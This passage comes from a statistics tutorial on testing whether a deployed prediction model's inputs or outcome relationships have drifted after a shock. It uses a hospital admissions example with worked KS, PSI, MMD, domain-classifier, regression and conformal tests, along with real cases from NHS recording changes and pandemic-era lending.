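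Differences from a window a year earlier may also reflect ordinary trends over that year. Using several earlier years shows how large the effect of those trends usually is. Suppose older patients made up 29%, 32% and 30% of April arrivals in the three years before the shock. A share of 28% after the shock would be unremarkable, but the 7.5% in shock A would be far outside the normal range. An earlier year that had its own shock does not belong in this comparison.

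Analysts can check any drift test the same way, by running the whole procedure on two pre-shock periods with the same season, window length and number of cases as in the real comparison. With enough cases, nearly any two periods will show a statistically significant difference, so the analyst checks whether the difference after the shock is larger than usual. A handful of earlier years gives only a rough idea of what is usual. If ten years differed purely at random, the latest would still have the lowest share of older patients one time in ten.

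A drift test that raises no alarm before the shock is reassuring only if it can detect real change. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) counts the days on which drift detectors raise false alarms over 30 drift-free days and measures how often they detect drift that the researchers added. With default settings, a detector based on the maximum mean discrepancy gave very few false alarms but missed nearly all the added drift. An analyst can check for this problem by altering a pre-shock sample, for instance by removing a third of its older patients, and seeing whether the test detects the change.

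### Whether the outcome record changed

The recorded outcome, Y*, can also differ from the true outcome. A shock may change the definition of the outcome, the codes staff use for it, or the share of outcomes that are recorded in the database.

Something similar to the invented example happened in English hospitals. Some patients who would otherwise need a ward bed receive same-day emergency care and go home that evening. In 2021, 119 of 128 providers in an audit recorded at least some of this care as admissions. The health service then told hospitals to record it in a separate emergency data set. The main Manchester hospital trust switched in September 2022. Its recorded emergency admissions fell from 41,120 in the last four months of 2021 to 28,250 in the same months of 2022, a drop of 31% (NHS England, *Impact of changes to recording of Same Day Emergency Care Activity*, 2023).

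Of the 12,870 admissions that disappeared, 10,010 had no overnight stay, which fits a change in recording. The rest may have disappeared for other reasons, and COVID-19 cases also fell between the two periods. A similar recording change could reproduce shock B exactly. If half of the older patients' admissions, and none of the younger patients', were same-day stays, moving those stays to another data set would cut the recorded admission rate for older patients from 60% to 30% without any change in what doctors did.

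The best repair is to count same-day care in both windows or in neither. NHS England could not do this precisely, because the old records did not clearly identify such care. Instead, it used a rough substitute based on the type of department and the length of stay, which implied a larger effect on patients under 20. But in Manchester the fall was similar at all ages, so relabelling the old Manchester records with this substitute could create a false change in the relation between age and admission.

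Hospitals also switched at different times, so no single date separates the old national records from the new ones. In *Reporting same day emergency care activity* (2026), NHS England has since told hospitals to record same-day care by specialist teams as admissions again by April 2027. It warns that after a hospital switches back, its mortality score, which uses 12 months of data, will typically take a year to become comparable with the scores of hospitals that already record this care as admissions.

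Changes caused by payment holidays are harder to diagnose because the answer depends on what the bank wants to predict. According to Banco de España, Spain's central bank, instalments covered by an eligible pandemic payment holiday did not count as past due. For a model that predicts missed instalments, this is real concept drift. If the bank wants to predict whether a borrower can afford to pay, the record has changed but the borrower's situation may not have. The records still contain some information about ability to pay, because guidance from the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2020) required banks to keep identifying borrowers with longer-term difficulties.

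Most US student loan borrowers had no payment due until October 2023. For the following year they had to pay, but credit reports left out missed payments. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Fed, combined credit reports with government records and estimated that 15.6% of student debt was more than 30 days late by the end of that year. According to the New York Fed, credit reports showed less than 1% as at least 90 days late in the last quarter of 2024, then 7.74% in the next quarter, when reporting resumed. Because the cut-offs differ, missing reports explain only part of the gap between 15.6% and less than 1%. Even so, a model trained on credit reports would have missed much of the difficulty borrowers had in repaying.

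A stable outcome rate can be equally hard to interpret. In Tan's data, 0.83–0.89% of the loans from 2015 and 2016 became seriously late, compared with 0.68% of those from 2020 and 1.00% from 2021, although US unemployment had briefly reached 14.8%. House prices were rising, which helps borrowers, but payment relief also affected which loans were recorded as late. It could hide distress or make borrowers who had only paused payments look late, and Tan did not assume whether it raised or lowered the recorded rate.

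### Equal time for outcomes to appear

Even accurate outcome records take time to become complete. Federal student loans go into default after 270 days of missed payments. Liberty Street Economics reports that late payments reappeared on credit reports in early 2025, but new defaults appeared only in the last quarter, when about 1 million borrowers defaulted. An analyst who compared default rates in the summer of 2025 would have found no new defaults.

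Suppose the hospital also predicts whether patients will return within 30 days of discharge. If 12% do, and their returns are spread evenly over the 30 days, only about 6% of patients discharged in the last 30 days will have returned so far, because they have had an average of 15 days to do so. If the hospital compares them with last year's patients, who have all had the full 30 days, the risk will appear to have halved.

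Keeping only the cases with a final outcome makes the problem worse. A return is final as soon as it happens, but a patient counts as not returning only after the full 30 days, so every recent case with a final outcome would be a return. Leest and colleagues had a similar problem with completed loans, where recent loans appeared only if they had ended early. They limited the bias by sampling only from the first 24 months of their evaluation period. The general solution is to give every case the same follow-up time and leave out cases too recent to have had it. If that leaves too few cases, the analyst can shorten the follow-up in both windows, for example to seven days, as long as the outcome over that shorter period is still useful.

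### Checklist before testing for drift

1. List the dates on which the event, the recording systems and the outcome definition changed.
2. Compare blanks, zeros, default values, units, codes and failed joins before and after the event. Repair any faults, or flag the affected values.
3. Remove the transition period and any earlier case whose outcome period runs past the event.
4. Take the reference window from the same months of earlier years.
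5. Apply the same outcome definition and follow-up time to both windows, and check the totals against a separate record, such as bed use.
6. Run the planned test on two pre-shock periods, then on a pre-shock sample with an artificial change.

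## Testing whether the inputs have moved

The hospital can test the inputs without outcome data, so it can run these tests within days of a shock. They compare P(X) in the reference and post-shock windows, so a positive result shows only that P(X) has changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats this as testing for covariate shift, but notes that the tests rely on P(Y|X) having stayed the same.

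### One input at a time

For a numerical input such as age in years, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Let F(x) be the share of cases with a value of x or less. The test finds the value at which this share differs most between the windows:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_post(x)|

If nothing has changed and each window holds n cases, D exceeds 1.36 × √(2/n) only about 5% of the time. With 1,000 patients in each window, that limit is 0.061. In shock A, the gap at the boundary between younger and older patients is 0.225.

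The KS test is weak at the extremes of a distribution. Suppose 2% of patients are over 90 and all of them stop coming. D is then only 0.02, and the test misses the disappearance of a whole group. A chi-squared test, which compares counts in categories, would find it:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here O is the number of cases in a category in one window, and E is the number we would expect if the category had the same share of cases in both windows. The hospital saw 20 patients aged over 90 before the shock and none after it, where we would expect 10 in each window. Together with the counts for everyone else, this gives X² = 20.2, which is above the 5% limit of 3.84 for two categories.

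The chi-squared test also works for categories without a natural order, which the KS test cannot handle. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of whether a customer applied for a loan in a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call.

The chi-squared approximation is unreliable when categories hold few cases. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring categories, and *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) does so until every count is at least 5. In the hospital, that rule would merge the missing over-90s with the next age group and might hide the change. A permutation test avoids the need to merge. The analyst pools the cases, shuffles the window labels many times, recalculates the statistic each time, and counts how often it is at least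 as large as in the real data.

All these tests assume that cases are independent. Weekly visits by one patient, or visits by a family who arrive together, add less information than the same number of visits by unrelated people, so the p-value comes out too small. Running the test on ordinary pre-shock periods shows how far this distorts the results.

Testing many inputs causes false alarms. A hospital that tests 50 unrelated inputs at the 5% level has a 92% chance of at least one alarm when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so an input raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the inputs are related, but it makes each test less sensitive. With 1,000 patients per window, the share of older patients has to fall by about 6.5 percentage points to raise an alarm, instead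 of 4.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI), which measures the size of a change rather than its statistical significance. The analyst divides an input into groups and compares each group's share before the shock, q, with its share afterwards, p:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q)

In shock A, older patients contribute (0.075 − 0.3) × ln(0.075 / 0.3) = 0.31 to the PSI and younger patients contribute 0.06, for a total of 0.37. This is well above 0.25, the threshold for a substantial change under a rule of thumb that du Pisanie and colleagues attribute to Lewis. Under the same rule, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and one from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change.

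In shock B the age mix stays the same, so the PSI is exactly 0, and no other statistic computed from the inputs alone would reveal the new admission rule.

The usual PSI thresholds do not depend on the number of cases or groups. When the input distribution has not changed, the PSI is roughly (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the window sizes and k is the number of groups. With ten groups and 100 cases per window, the PSI averages about 0.18 and exceeds 0.25 nearly one time in five. With 10,000 cases per window, the average is about 0.002. Du Pisanie and colleagues set the threshold by drawing many samples of the current window's size from the earlier group proportions and measuring how high the PSI goes by chance.

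Chance can also hide a real change when the PSI is close to the 0.25 threshold. In a simulation in *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), one altered input had an average PSI above 0.25, but 27.5% of the samples had a PSI below the threshold.

A group that is empty in one window makes the PSI infinite or undefined. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026) recommends either merging adjacent groups or using a permutation test with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which tolerates empty groups. An infinite PSI is still useful because it shows that some kind of case has appeared or vanished.

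If the reference window is old, a drift alarm can stay on permanently, and then it can't show that a particular shock changed anything. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) fitted a model to loans that the US lender Lending Club made in 2008 and compared the inputs in each later year with those from 2008. The PSI for the inputs was already 0.51 in 2009 and reached 1.96 in 2018.

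Banks often calculate a PSI for the model's predictions as well. This focuses on input changes that affect the predictions, but it can miss others. In Solozobov's data the PSI for the predictions was only 0.01 in 2009, when the inputs had already moved a lot. The average prediction is an even cruder check because, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, one input can raise predicted risk while another lowers it by the same amount.

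### Changes in combinations of inputs

Testing each input separately can miss a change in how the inputs combine. For example, 30% of the hospital's patients could be older and 30% could arrive by ambulance both before and after a shock, even if more of the older patients arrive by ambulance afterward.

| Share of arrivals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Older, by ambulance | 24% | 9% |
| Older, other | 6% | 21% |
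| Younger, by ambulance | 6% | 21% |
| Younger, other | 64% | 49% |

The PSI is 0 for age and for ambulance use, but 0.56 for their four combinations. Dozens of inputs have too many combinations to tabulate, so the analyst needs a test that uses all the inputs together.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Barboza and colleagues used to compare windows in their simulations, is such a test. It starts from a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two cases. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they grow further apart. The squared MMD is

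MMD² = average k within the reference window + average k within the post-shock window − 2 × average k between the windows

If the windows have the same distribution, cases from different windows are on average as similar as cases from the same window, and the result is 0. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the result is 0 only if the distributions are identical, as *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes. In a finite sample it is never exactly 0, so the p-value comes from a permutation test.

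The result depends on how the analyst scales the inputs and on how quickly the kernel falls with distance. If income is in euros and age in years, income will dominate the distances. Unchanged inputs can also hide a change in another input. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* poses this difficulty in its simulated drift, which changes only age, by 5 to 20 years. The calculation also compares every pair of cases, so ten times as many cases take about a hundred times as long.

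Separate tests can be more sensitive than a joint test. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) simulated shifts in images of digits and everyday objects by adding noise, rotating the images or removing part of one class. With 1,000 new images, separate KS tests on an image classifier's outputs detected 70% of the shifts, even after a Bonferroni correction, while the best version of MMD detected 61%. With 100 images, they detected 47% and 43%. These results may not apply to a hospital with 20 recorded inputs, because raw pixels are hard to test directly.

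Removing one class changes P(Y), but the tests can detect it without labels. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which repeats these experiments, explains that MMD detects this change through its effect on the inputs. An MMD alarm is therefore as compatible with label shift as with covariate shift.

### The domain classifier

A domain classifier is a model trained to predict from a case's inputs whether the case comes from the reference window or the post-shock window. The analyst labels the reference cases 0 and the post-shock cases 1, trains the classifier on half of each window, and tests it on the other half. If it does better than chance in the test, the inputs have changed.

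Rabanser and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy with 50%, which requires equal numbers of test cases from each window. If 90% of cases came from the reference window, a classifier could be right 90% of the time by always guessing "before". ROC AUC avoids this problem. With post-shock cases as the positives, an AUC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot separate the windows, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

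In shock A, the PSI is far above its alarm threshold because the older group shrank to a quarter of its former share. But the ROC AUC is only 0.61, because most patients in both windows are in the younger group, and the data contain nothing that distinguishes younger patients in one window from those in the other.

The classifier's output also gives the density ratio, which is how much more common a given input is after the shock than before. If c(x) is the estimated probability that a case with inputs x comes from the post-shock window, the ratio is

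density ratio = c(x) / (1 − c(x)) × (reference cases / post-shock cases)

With windows of equal size, c is 0.2 for an older patient in shock A, so the ratio is 0.25. For a younger patient, the ratio is 1.32. Errors in c become large errors in the ratio when c is close to 0 or 1.

To see which inputs changed, the analyst can shuffle one input at a time in the test cases and measure how far the ROC AUC falls. A large fall means the classifier relied on that input. This test can mislead when inputs are related. If older patients also take more medicines, the classifier may rely on the number of medicines and hardly use age, so the analyst should also compare the distribution of each leading input directly.

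Looking at individual cases can also help show how the inputs differ. Rabanser and colleagues found a difference between the original training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although they had assumed that both sets were random samples from one source. Many of the cases that the classifier rated most distinctive were sixes. The training sixes leaned slightly to the right, and the test sixes were more open and centred. The difference did not harm the digit classifier's performance.

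The domain classifier needs a fair number of cases. In the same experiments, it detected 21% of the shifts with 100 new images and 51% with 1,000, fewer than separate KS tests or MMD detected at either size. A classifier that is too simple will also miss changes in combinations of inputs. A linear model with only age and ambulance use as inputs would miss the change in the four-way table, which a decision tree would detect.

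#### Keeping the calendar out

Some inputs reveal the date of a case. If the hospital numbers its arrivals in order, every post-shock number is higher than every reference number. A classifier given this number will reach a ROC AUC of 1 even if the same kinds of patients keep coming. It can separate the two periods without any other input, so its list of important inputs will contain nothing about the patients. Its density ratios will all be close to zero or extremely large.

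Dates, record numbers, software versions and running totals let the classifier tell the two windows apart even when nothing else has changed. So does a figure that is the same for every case in a month, such as the national unemployment rate. Weekday and hour of arrival are safe if both windows cover them evenly, and month of the year is safe if both windows cover the same months. Training the classifier on two ordinary pre-shock periods is a good check. If it separates them almost perfectly, the data probably still contain an input that tracks the calendar.

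The analyst should exclude these inputs from the classifier but note whether the deployed model uses them. A model that relies on record numbers will receive only unfamiliar values after the shock, which is a problem regardless of what happens to the other inputs.

### Significant but tiny changes

Suppose the older share rises from 30% to 31%, with 100,000 patients in each window. The pooled share is 30.5%, so

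z = 0.01 / √(0.305 × 0.695 × 2 / 100,000) ≈ 4.9

The z of 4.9 is well above 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce a value that large only about once in a million comparisons. But the PSI is only 0.0005, so the shift is small. If the hospital still admits each age group at the old rate, it will admit 4 more patients per 1,000 arrivals. In shock A, the change in the age mix alone leads to 90 fewer admissions per 1,000.

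| | Shock A | Shock B | Older share rises from 30% to 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS distance | 0.225 | 0 | 0.01 |
| PSI | 0.37 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| MMD² (k = 1 for the same age group, otherwise 0) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| ROC AUC of a domain classifier | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.505 |
| Average effect size | 0.49 | 0 | 0.02 |

The last row shows a measure that du Pisanie and colleagues propose for large samples. They divide the change in each group's share by √(q(1 − q)), then average the results, using the old shares as weights. They suggest treating values above 0.1 as practically significant, but this threshold is also a rule of thumb, based on simulated examples.

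### Detected changes and actual harm

The sales forecasts that Eck and colleagues monitored stayed accurate while their inputs drifted. Every KS test was highly significant, but none was operationally meaningful. In one of their data sets, each window held 332,000 combinations of product and location, so any KS distance above 0.0033 was significant at the 5% level. On one day, the distance for the model's predictions was 0.065, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, although the two distributions had much the same shape. Because there was no real decline in accuracy, the researchers could not find out whether the tests would have warned of one.

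*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) compares failures and successes across eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting the payment terms of an order. The models learned from data from before February 2020, and Lee tested them on data from after July 2020. Each model used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Lee used data from February to July 2020 to set the size of these sets for about 90% coverage, meaning that about 90% of them would contain the right answer.

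MMD, a domain classifier and the PSI detected a change in all eight tasks, but the strength of their signals had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. Coverage fell by 77.1 percentage points for payment terms and by 0.1 percentage points for sales office.

Shift was easy to detect in this study. Lee counted any PSI above 0.002 as a shift, whereas the customary threshold is 0.1. The domain classifier scored above 99.9%, perhaps because some inputs tracked the date. In two of the tasks with the worst losses, the most important input was the document number, and new orders get new numbers. Eight tasks are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

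Two models can respond very differently to the same change in inputs. On the task of predicting shipping conditions, a LightGBM model lost 71.6 points of coverage, while a CatBoost model lost 1.1, although both programs combine many small decision trees. On another task, the CatBoost model did much worse than the LightGBM one. No test that looks only at the inputs could have predicted these differences, because they depend on what each model had learned to rely on.

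### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. The deployed model looked for 14 findings. In March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage spread rapidly, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses.

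The researchers compared three detectors that need no labels, all using MMD with a permutation test. One used 512 numbers from a network that compresses images, another used the model's 14 outputs, and the third combined the two. The researchers also tracked the model's ROC AUC, using labels that a program extracted from the radiologists' reports.

The pandemic experiment compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between them, and moved both periods forward through time. The combined detector signalled a change after the first wave began and again after it ended, both times with a delay. The model's average ROC AUC hardly changed. The main text reports this experiment only for the combined detector, so it is unclear whether the images or the outputs alone would have been enough to detect the changes.

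The design helps explain these results. Because the reference period moved too, images from the first wave eventually became the reference, and the return to more ordinary images then counted as a change. A fixed pre-pandemic reference would have shown whether the images had gone back to normal. When too few patients came, the researchers lengthened the periods until they had 500 images, which may have added to the delay. They also did not correct for repeated testing, so an isolated alarm could be due to chance.

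In further experiments, they created artificial changes by adding patients of one kind to a sample. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined detector flagged the change when an extra 5% of the images came from patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed an extra 30% for patients over 65. This may be partly because the younger group made up only 6% of patients, so adding 5% nearly doubled its share. But rarity does not explain everything, because the detector was better at detecting extra inpatients, who were 57% of patients, than extra outpatients, who were 19%.

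Detection depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers added male patients, the combined detector reached p < 0.05 with 4,000 images once the addition was 40%, but with 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1. The detector did pick up the pandemic shift with samples of 500, so the pandemic must have changed the images considerably. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, which would limit the alarm's use after a sudden shock.

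### Checking overlap

A test for concept drift compares the outcomes of similar cases before and after the shock, so similar cases must exist in both windows. When the model has few inputs, the analyst can count the similar cases in each window. In shock A, 300 of the 1,000 arrivals before the shock are older patients, compared with 75 of the 1,000 after it. With 75 patients, the hospital can estimate an admission rate of 60% to within about 11 percentage points, which is enough to notice a fall to 30%. If only 200 patients arrived after the shock, 15 would be older, and the margin would be about 25 points.

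du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simple summary, the overlapping statistic, which adds up the smaller of the two shares for each group. For shock A it is 0.7 + 0.075 = 0.775. Eck and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya coefficient, Σ √(pq), which also runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions and is 0.95 for shock A. Neither reveals where overlap is missing. If the 2% of patients over 90 all stay away, the overlapping statistic is still 0.98, but the hospital has no post-shock evidence about them at all.

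When there are many inputs, the domain classifier can find the kinds of case that are common in one window but rare in the other. The analyst plots its scores for held-out cases from each window. If the windows are the same size, a score of 0.95 means that such cases are 19 times as common after the shock as before, so there are few earlier cases to compare them with. Scores near 0 mark the kinds of case that have almost disappeared. The analyst can then read a sample of cases from each end of the score range to see who they are.

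For inputs with many distinct values, such as product codes, Lee divides the number of values that occur in both periods by the number that occur in either. The result was 0.02 for document numbers and 0.61 for the sales organisation, the main input for the task that lost almost no coverage.

Reweighting cannot help where overlap is missing, because there are no old cases to give more weight to. The analyst can sometimes restore overlap by using wider age bands, extending the reference window back more years, or leaving out an input unrelated to the outcome, such as a record number. Each step treats more cases as alike, and if they are not, a change in the mix within a band can look like concept drift. For example, merging patients in their eighties with those over 90 is reasonable only if the hospital admits both at similar rates.

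If no such step is justified, the analyst should compare only the cases that overlap and report how many do not. A monitor based on the method in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) has a category for these cases, "incomparable", alongside real and virtual drift. If a kind of patient has stopped coming, the question can wait until they return. A new kind of patient is more urgent, because the model is making predictions about them without having learned from anyone similar. Staff should decide those cases without the model until the hospital has recorded outcomes for such patients.

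## Testing whether outcomes have changed for the same inputs

Once the hospital has recorded outcomes for some post-shock patients, it can test directly whether P(Y|X) has changed. The simplest test compares admission rates within an age group before and after the shock. More elaborate tests train several models to compare patients on dozens of inputs at once.

### Comparing rates within groups

In shock B, 300 of the 1,000 post-shock arrivals are older patients. At the old rate of 60%, the hospital would admit 180 of them, but it admits only 90. Let O be the observed number of admissions, E the expected number, n the number of patients and p the old rate. Then

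z = (O − E) / √(n p (1 − p)) = (90 − 180) / √(300 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ −10.6

Chance would almost never produce such a value. The calculation treats the old rate as exact, but if the 60% comes from 300 older patients in the reference window, it has its own sampling error. Comparing the two observed rates then gives a z of about −7.4.

For younger patients, observed and expected admissions are both 140, so z is 0. To test all groups together, the analyst sums the squared z values and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per group. Squaring prevents a fall in one group from cancelling a rise in another.

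Covariate shift can leave too little data for this test. Suppose older patients also stay away, as in shock A, and the hospital has only 200 post-shock outcomes so far, 15 of them for older patients. At the old rate it would have admitted 9 of those 15, but it admitted 5, so z is about −2.1. That is just past the 5% threshold of −1.96, but the normal approximation is poor for so few patients, and an exact binomial test gives a p-value of 0.06. With 15 older patients, the exact test would miss a fall from 60% to 30% about half the time.

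Failing to find a difference is therefore not evidence of covariate shift. Five admissions out of 15 are compatible with any true admission rate from about 12% to 62%, a range that includes both no change and a steep fall. To conclude that P(Y|X) has stayed the same, the hospital needs enough cases to rule out any change that would matter.

When groups are small, the analyst can again avoid the approximation by using a permutation test that shuffles the window labels only within each age group. If P(Y|X) has not changed, every such shuffle is equally likely, so the p-value is valid for any number of cases.

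### Regression with a period term

With ten or twenty inputs, most groups would contain a handful of patients or none. A regression model copes by assuming that the inputs combine in a simple way. Logistic regression, the usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome, adds up terms to give the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For the hospital, the analyst pools both windows and fits

log odds of admission = a + b × older + c × post + d × older × post

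where "older" is 1 for older patients and "post" is 1 for post-shock patients, and both are otherwise 0. The period term c is the change in log odds for younger patients. The interaction d is the additional change for older ones. If P(Y|X) has stayed the same, both are zero, and the analyst can test this by comparing how well the model fits with and without them. A model with more inputs gets one interaction for each.

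A quicker check uses the old model's prediction as the only input. A model is calibrated if outcomes occur at the rates it predicts. The analyst fits the following line to post-shock cases:

log odds of admission = α + β × log odds predicted by the old model

For a calibrated model, α is 0 and β is 1. The table shows the results both methods would give for the hospital, apart from sampling error. The last column uses the earlier example of label shift, in which the overall admission rate falls to 23%.

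| | Shock A | Shock B | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period term, c | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Interaction, d | 0 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Recalibration intercept, α | 0 | −0.97 | −0.45 |
| Recalibration slope, β | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |

The label shift multiplies everyone's odds by 0.63, so it appears as a period term with no interaction. In shock B the interaction is large, and the slope of 0.30 means the old predictions now overstate the difference between the two age groups.

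Recalibration compares patients with the same prediction, who may have different inputs. Suppose the model predicts a 40% chance of needing a bed for two equally common kinds of patient whose true rates are 30% and 50%, so the prediction is right on average. If a shock makes the second kind three quarters of these patients, 45% of them will need a bed, and this will look like concept drift although neither rate has changed. Real drift can also go unnoticed if the rate rises for one kind and falls for the other, leaving the average the same.

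### How a poor fit imitates concept drift

The period terms can mislead in a similar way if the regression has the wrong functional form. For example, a hospital might record three age bands and admit patients from each band at the same rate after a shock as before it.

| Age band | Admission rate in both windows | Share of arrivals before | Share of arrivals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 20% | 45% | 10% |
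| 50 to 74 | 20% | 45% | 45% |
| 75 and over | 60% | 10% | 45% |

An analyst fits a straight line to the admission rate, with the age bands numbered 0, 1 and 2. The line rises by 13 percentage points per band before the shock and by 27 afterwards. With 1,000 patients in each window, that difference is more than four standard errors, so the interaction between age and period is highly significant. Yet this is pure covariate shift. No straight line can pass through the bands' rates of 20%, 20% and 60%, so the best-fitting line depends on how patients are distributed across the bands.

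Giving each age band its own term solves the problem here. If age is recorded in years, a flexible curve does the same. Weighting the reference cases by the density ratio also works, because it gives both windows the same age mix. The line then fits both windows equally badly, with a slope of 27 points in each, and the false interaction disappears.

The analyst can also check for this error in advance by drawing a sample of pre-shock patients with the post-shock age mix and comparing it with an ordinary pre-shock sample. Any "drift" between the two must come from the shape of the regression or chance.

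### The general hypothesis

A conditional two-sample test is designed to avoid assuming any particular shape for P(Y|X). Its null hypothesis, the claim being tested, is that P(Y|X) is the same in both windows for every input that occurs in them. If Z records which window a case comes from, this means that Y is independent of Z given X. Under the null hypothesis, once a patient's inputs are known, knowing whether the patient arrived before or after the shock does not help predict admission.

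An ordinary two-sample test on inputs and outcomes together can reject when only the inputs have changed, so it does not test whether outcomes have changed for the same inputs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* proposes this comparison of P(X,Y) as a test for concept drift, assuming that P(X) has not changed. That assumption is often false after a shock. In shock A, the test would reject because fewer older patients come, and a reader could easily mistake the result for concept drift.

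Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, describe two general ways to build a valid test.

#### Converting a conditional independence test

Statisticians already have many tests of whether two variables are independent given a third. One is the generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters (2018) introduced in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. To use it here, let Z be 1 for post-shock cases and 0 for reference cases. The analyst fits one model that predicts the outcome from the inputs and another that predicts the window from the inputs, both on the pooled data. For each case, the two prediction errors are multiplied:

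R = (Y − predicted Y) × (Z − predicted Z)

If the outcome is independent of the window given the inputs, R averages zero. Under this null hypothesis, the test statistic, √n times the mean of R divided by the standard deviation of R, roughly follows a standard normal distribution. With 1,000 cases per window, shock B gives an average R of −0.0225 and a statistic of about −4.7.

This test averages over all patients, so it can miss changes in opposite directions. If the admission rate rose by 13 percentage points for younger patients and fell by 30 for older ones, the average change could be close to zero, and the test would then detect neither change.

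Conditional independence tests usually assume that the number of cases from each window is random, but here the analyst has fixed it. For this reason, Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, doubted that it made sense to convert the comparison of two windows into such a test. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by making the numbers random. They choose a total slightly smaller than the number of available cases and draw the number from each window from a binomial distribution. They then run the test on that many cases from each window and discard the others. With 2,000 cases in each window, this keeps 3,785 of the 4,000.

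Whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on the test. In one simulation with no concept drift, a kernel-based test called RCIT gave false alarms 50% of the time without the step and 4.8% with it. The generalised covariance measure stayed near 5% either way. For a test called WGSC, paired with random forests, the step raised the false alarm rate from around 5% to more than 25%.

#### Reweighting by the density ratio

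The second method makes the input mixes match and then applies an ordinary two-sample test to inputs and outcomes together. If r(X) is the density ratio, P(Y|X) is the same in both windows exactly when

P(X,Y) after the shock = r(X) × P(X,Y) before the shock

In shock A, the weight r is 0.25 for older patients. Admitted older patients made up 18% of arrivals before the shock, and 0.25 × 18% = 4.5%, which is their share afterwards. The other three combinations of age and outcome match too. In shock B, every weight is 1, so the expected share of admitted older patients is still 18%, but the actual share is 9%.

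After weighting, Lee and colleagues apply either MMD or a domain classifier that receives the outcome as well as the inputs. If outcomes have not changed for the same inputs, the classifier's weighted accuracy is 50%. They use 80% of the cases to estimate the density ratio and only 20% for the test, because an error in the ratio can produce the same result as concept drift.

Large weights also make estimates less precise. If the windows were reversed, so that the older share rose from 7.5% to 30%, each older patient in the reference window would have a weight of 4. Averages from the 1,000 weighted cases would be about as precise as averages from 580 unweighted ones.

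*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a simpler check that needs only a small labelled sample from after the shock. The analyst calculates the model's errors before and after the shock, weights those from the reference window by the density ratio, and compares the two distributions with a KS test. A rejection means that P(Y|X) has changed or that the estimated ratio is wrong. Passing doesn't rule out either problem, because some changes leave the errors the same size. For example, a model that used to forecast five admissions too many each day and now forecasts five too few has the same absolute error as before.

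### Hu and Lei's conformal test

Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, combine reweighting with ranks. They give each case a high score if its outcome was more typical before the shock than after, then test whether post-shock cases rank unusually low.

1. Split each window into a part for fitting models and a part for testing. Pair each of K post-shock test cases with its own batch of m reference cases.
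2. On the fitting part, train one domain classifier with only the inputs and another with the inputs and the outcome. The first gives the density ratio of the inputs. Together they give the score, V = P(Y|X) before the shock / P(Y|X) after it.
3. Weight the cases in each batch, and the post-shock case itself, by the density ratio, and scale the weights to add up to 1.
4. For each post-shock case, calculate U, the total weight of the reference cases with lower scores. For ties, including the case's own weight, add a random fraction of the weight.
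5. Average the K values of U and calculate T = √(12K) × (1/2 − average U). Reject the null at the 5% level if T is at least 1.645.

If P(Y|X) has not changed and the weights are right, U is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so its mean is 1/2 and its variance is 1/12, hence the 12 in the formula. Under concept drift, post-shock cases tend to have lower scores, so the mean falls.

In shock B, V is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 for older patients the hospital admits, 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 for older patients it sends home, and 1 for all younger patients. After the shock, fewer patients have a V of 2 and more have a V of 0.57. With batches of 10, U averages 0.43.

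With 1,000 patients in each window and m set to 10, Hu and Lei's guidelines for choosing K would allow at most 50 test cases. T would then be about √600 × 0.07 = 1.7. Even with perfect estimates of both ratios, the test would detect shock B only about half the time, whereas the simple comparison of admission rates gave a z of −7.4. An analyst who can form sensible groups should therefore do so before trying a general test.

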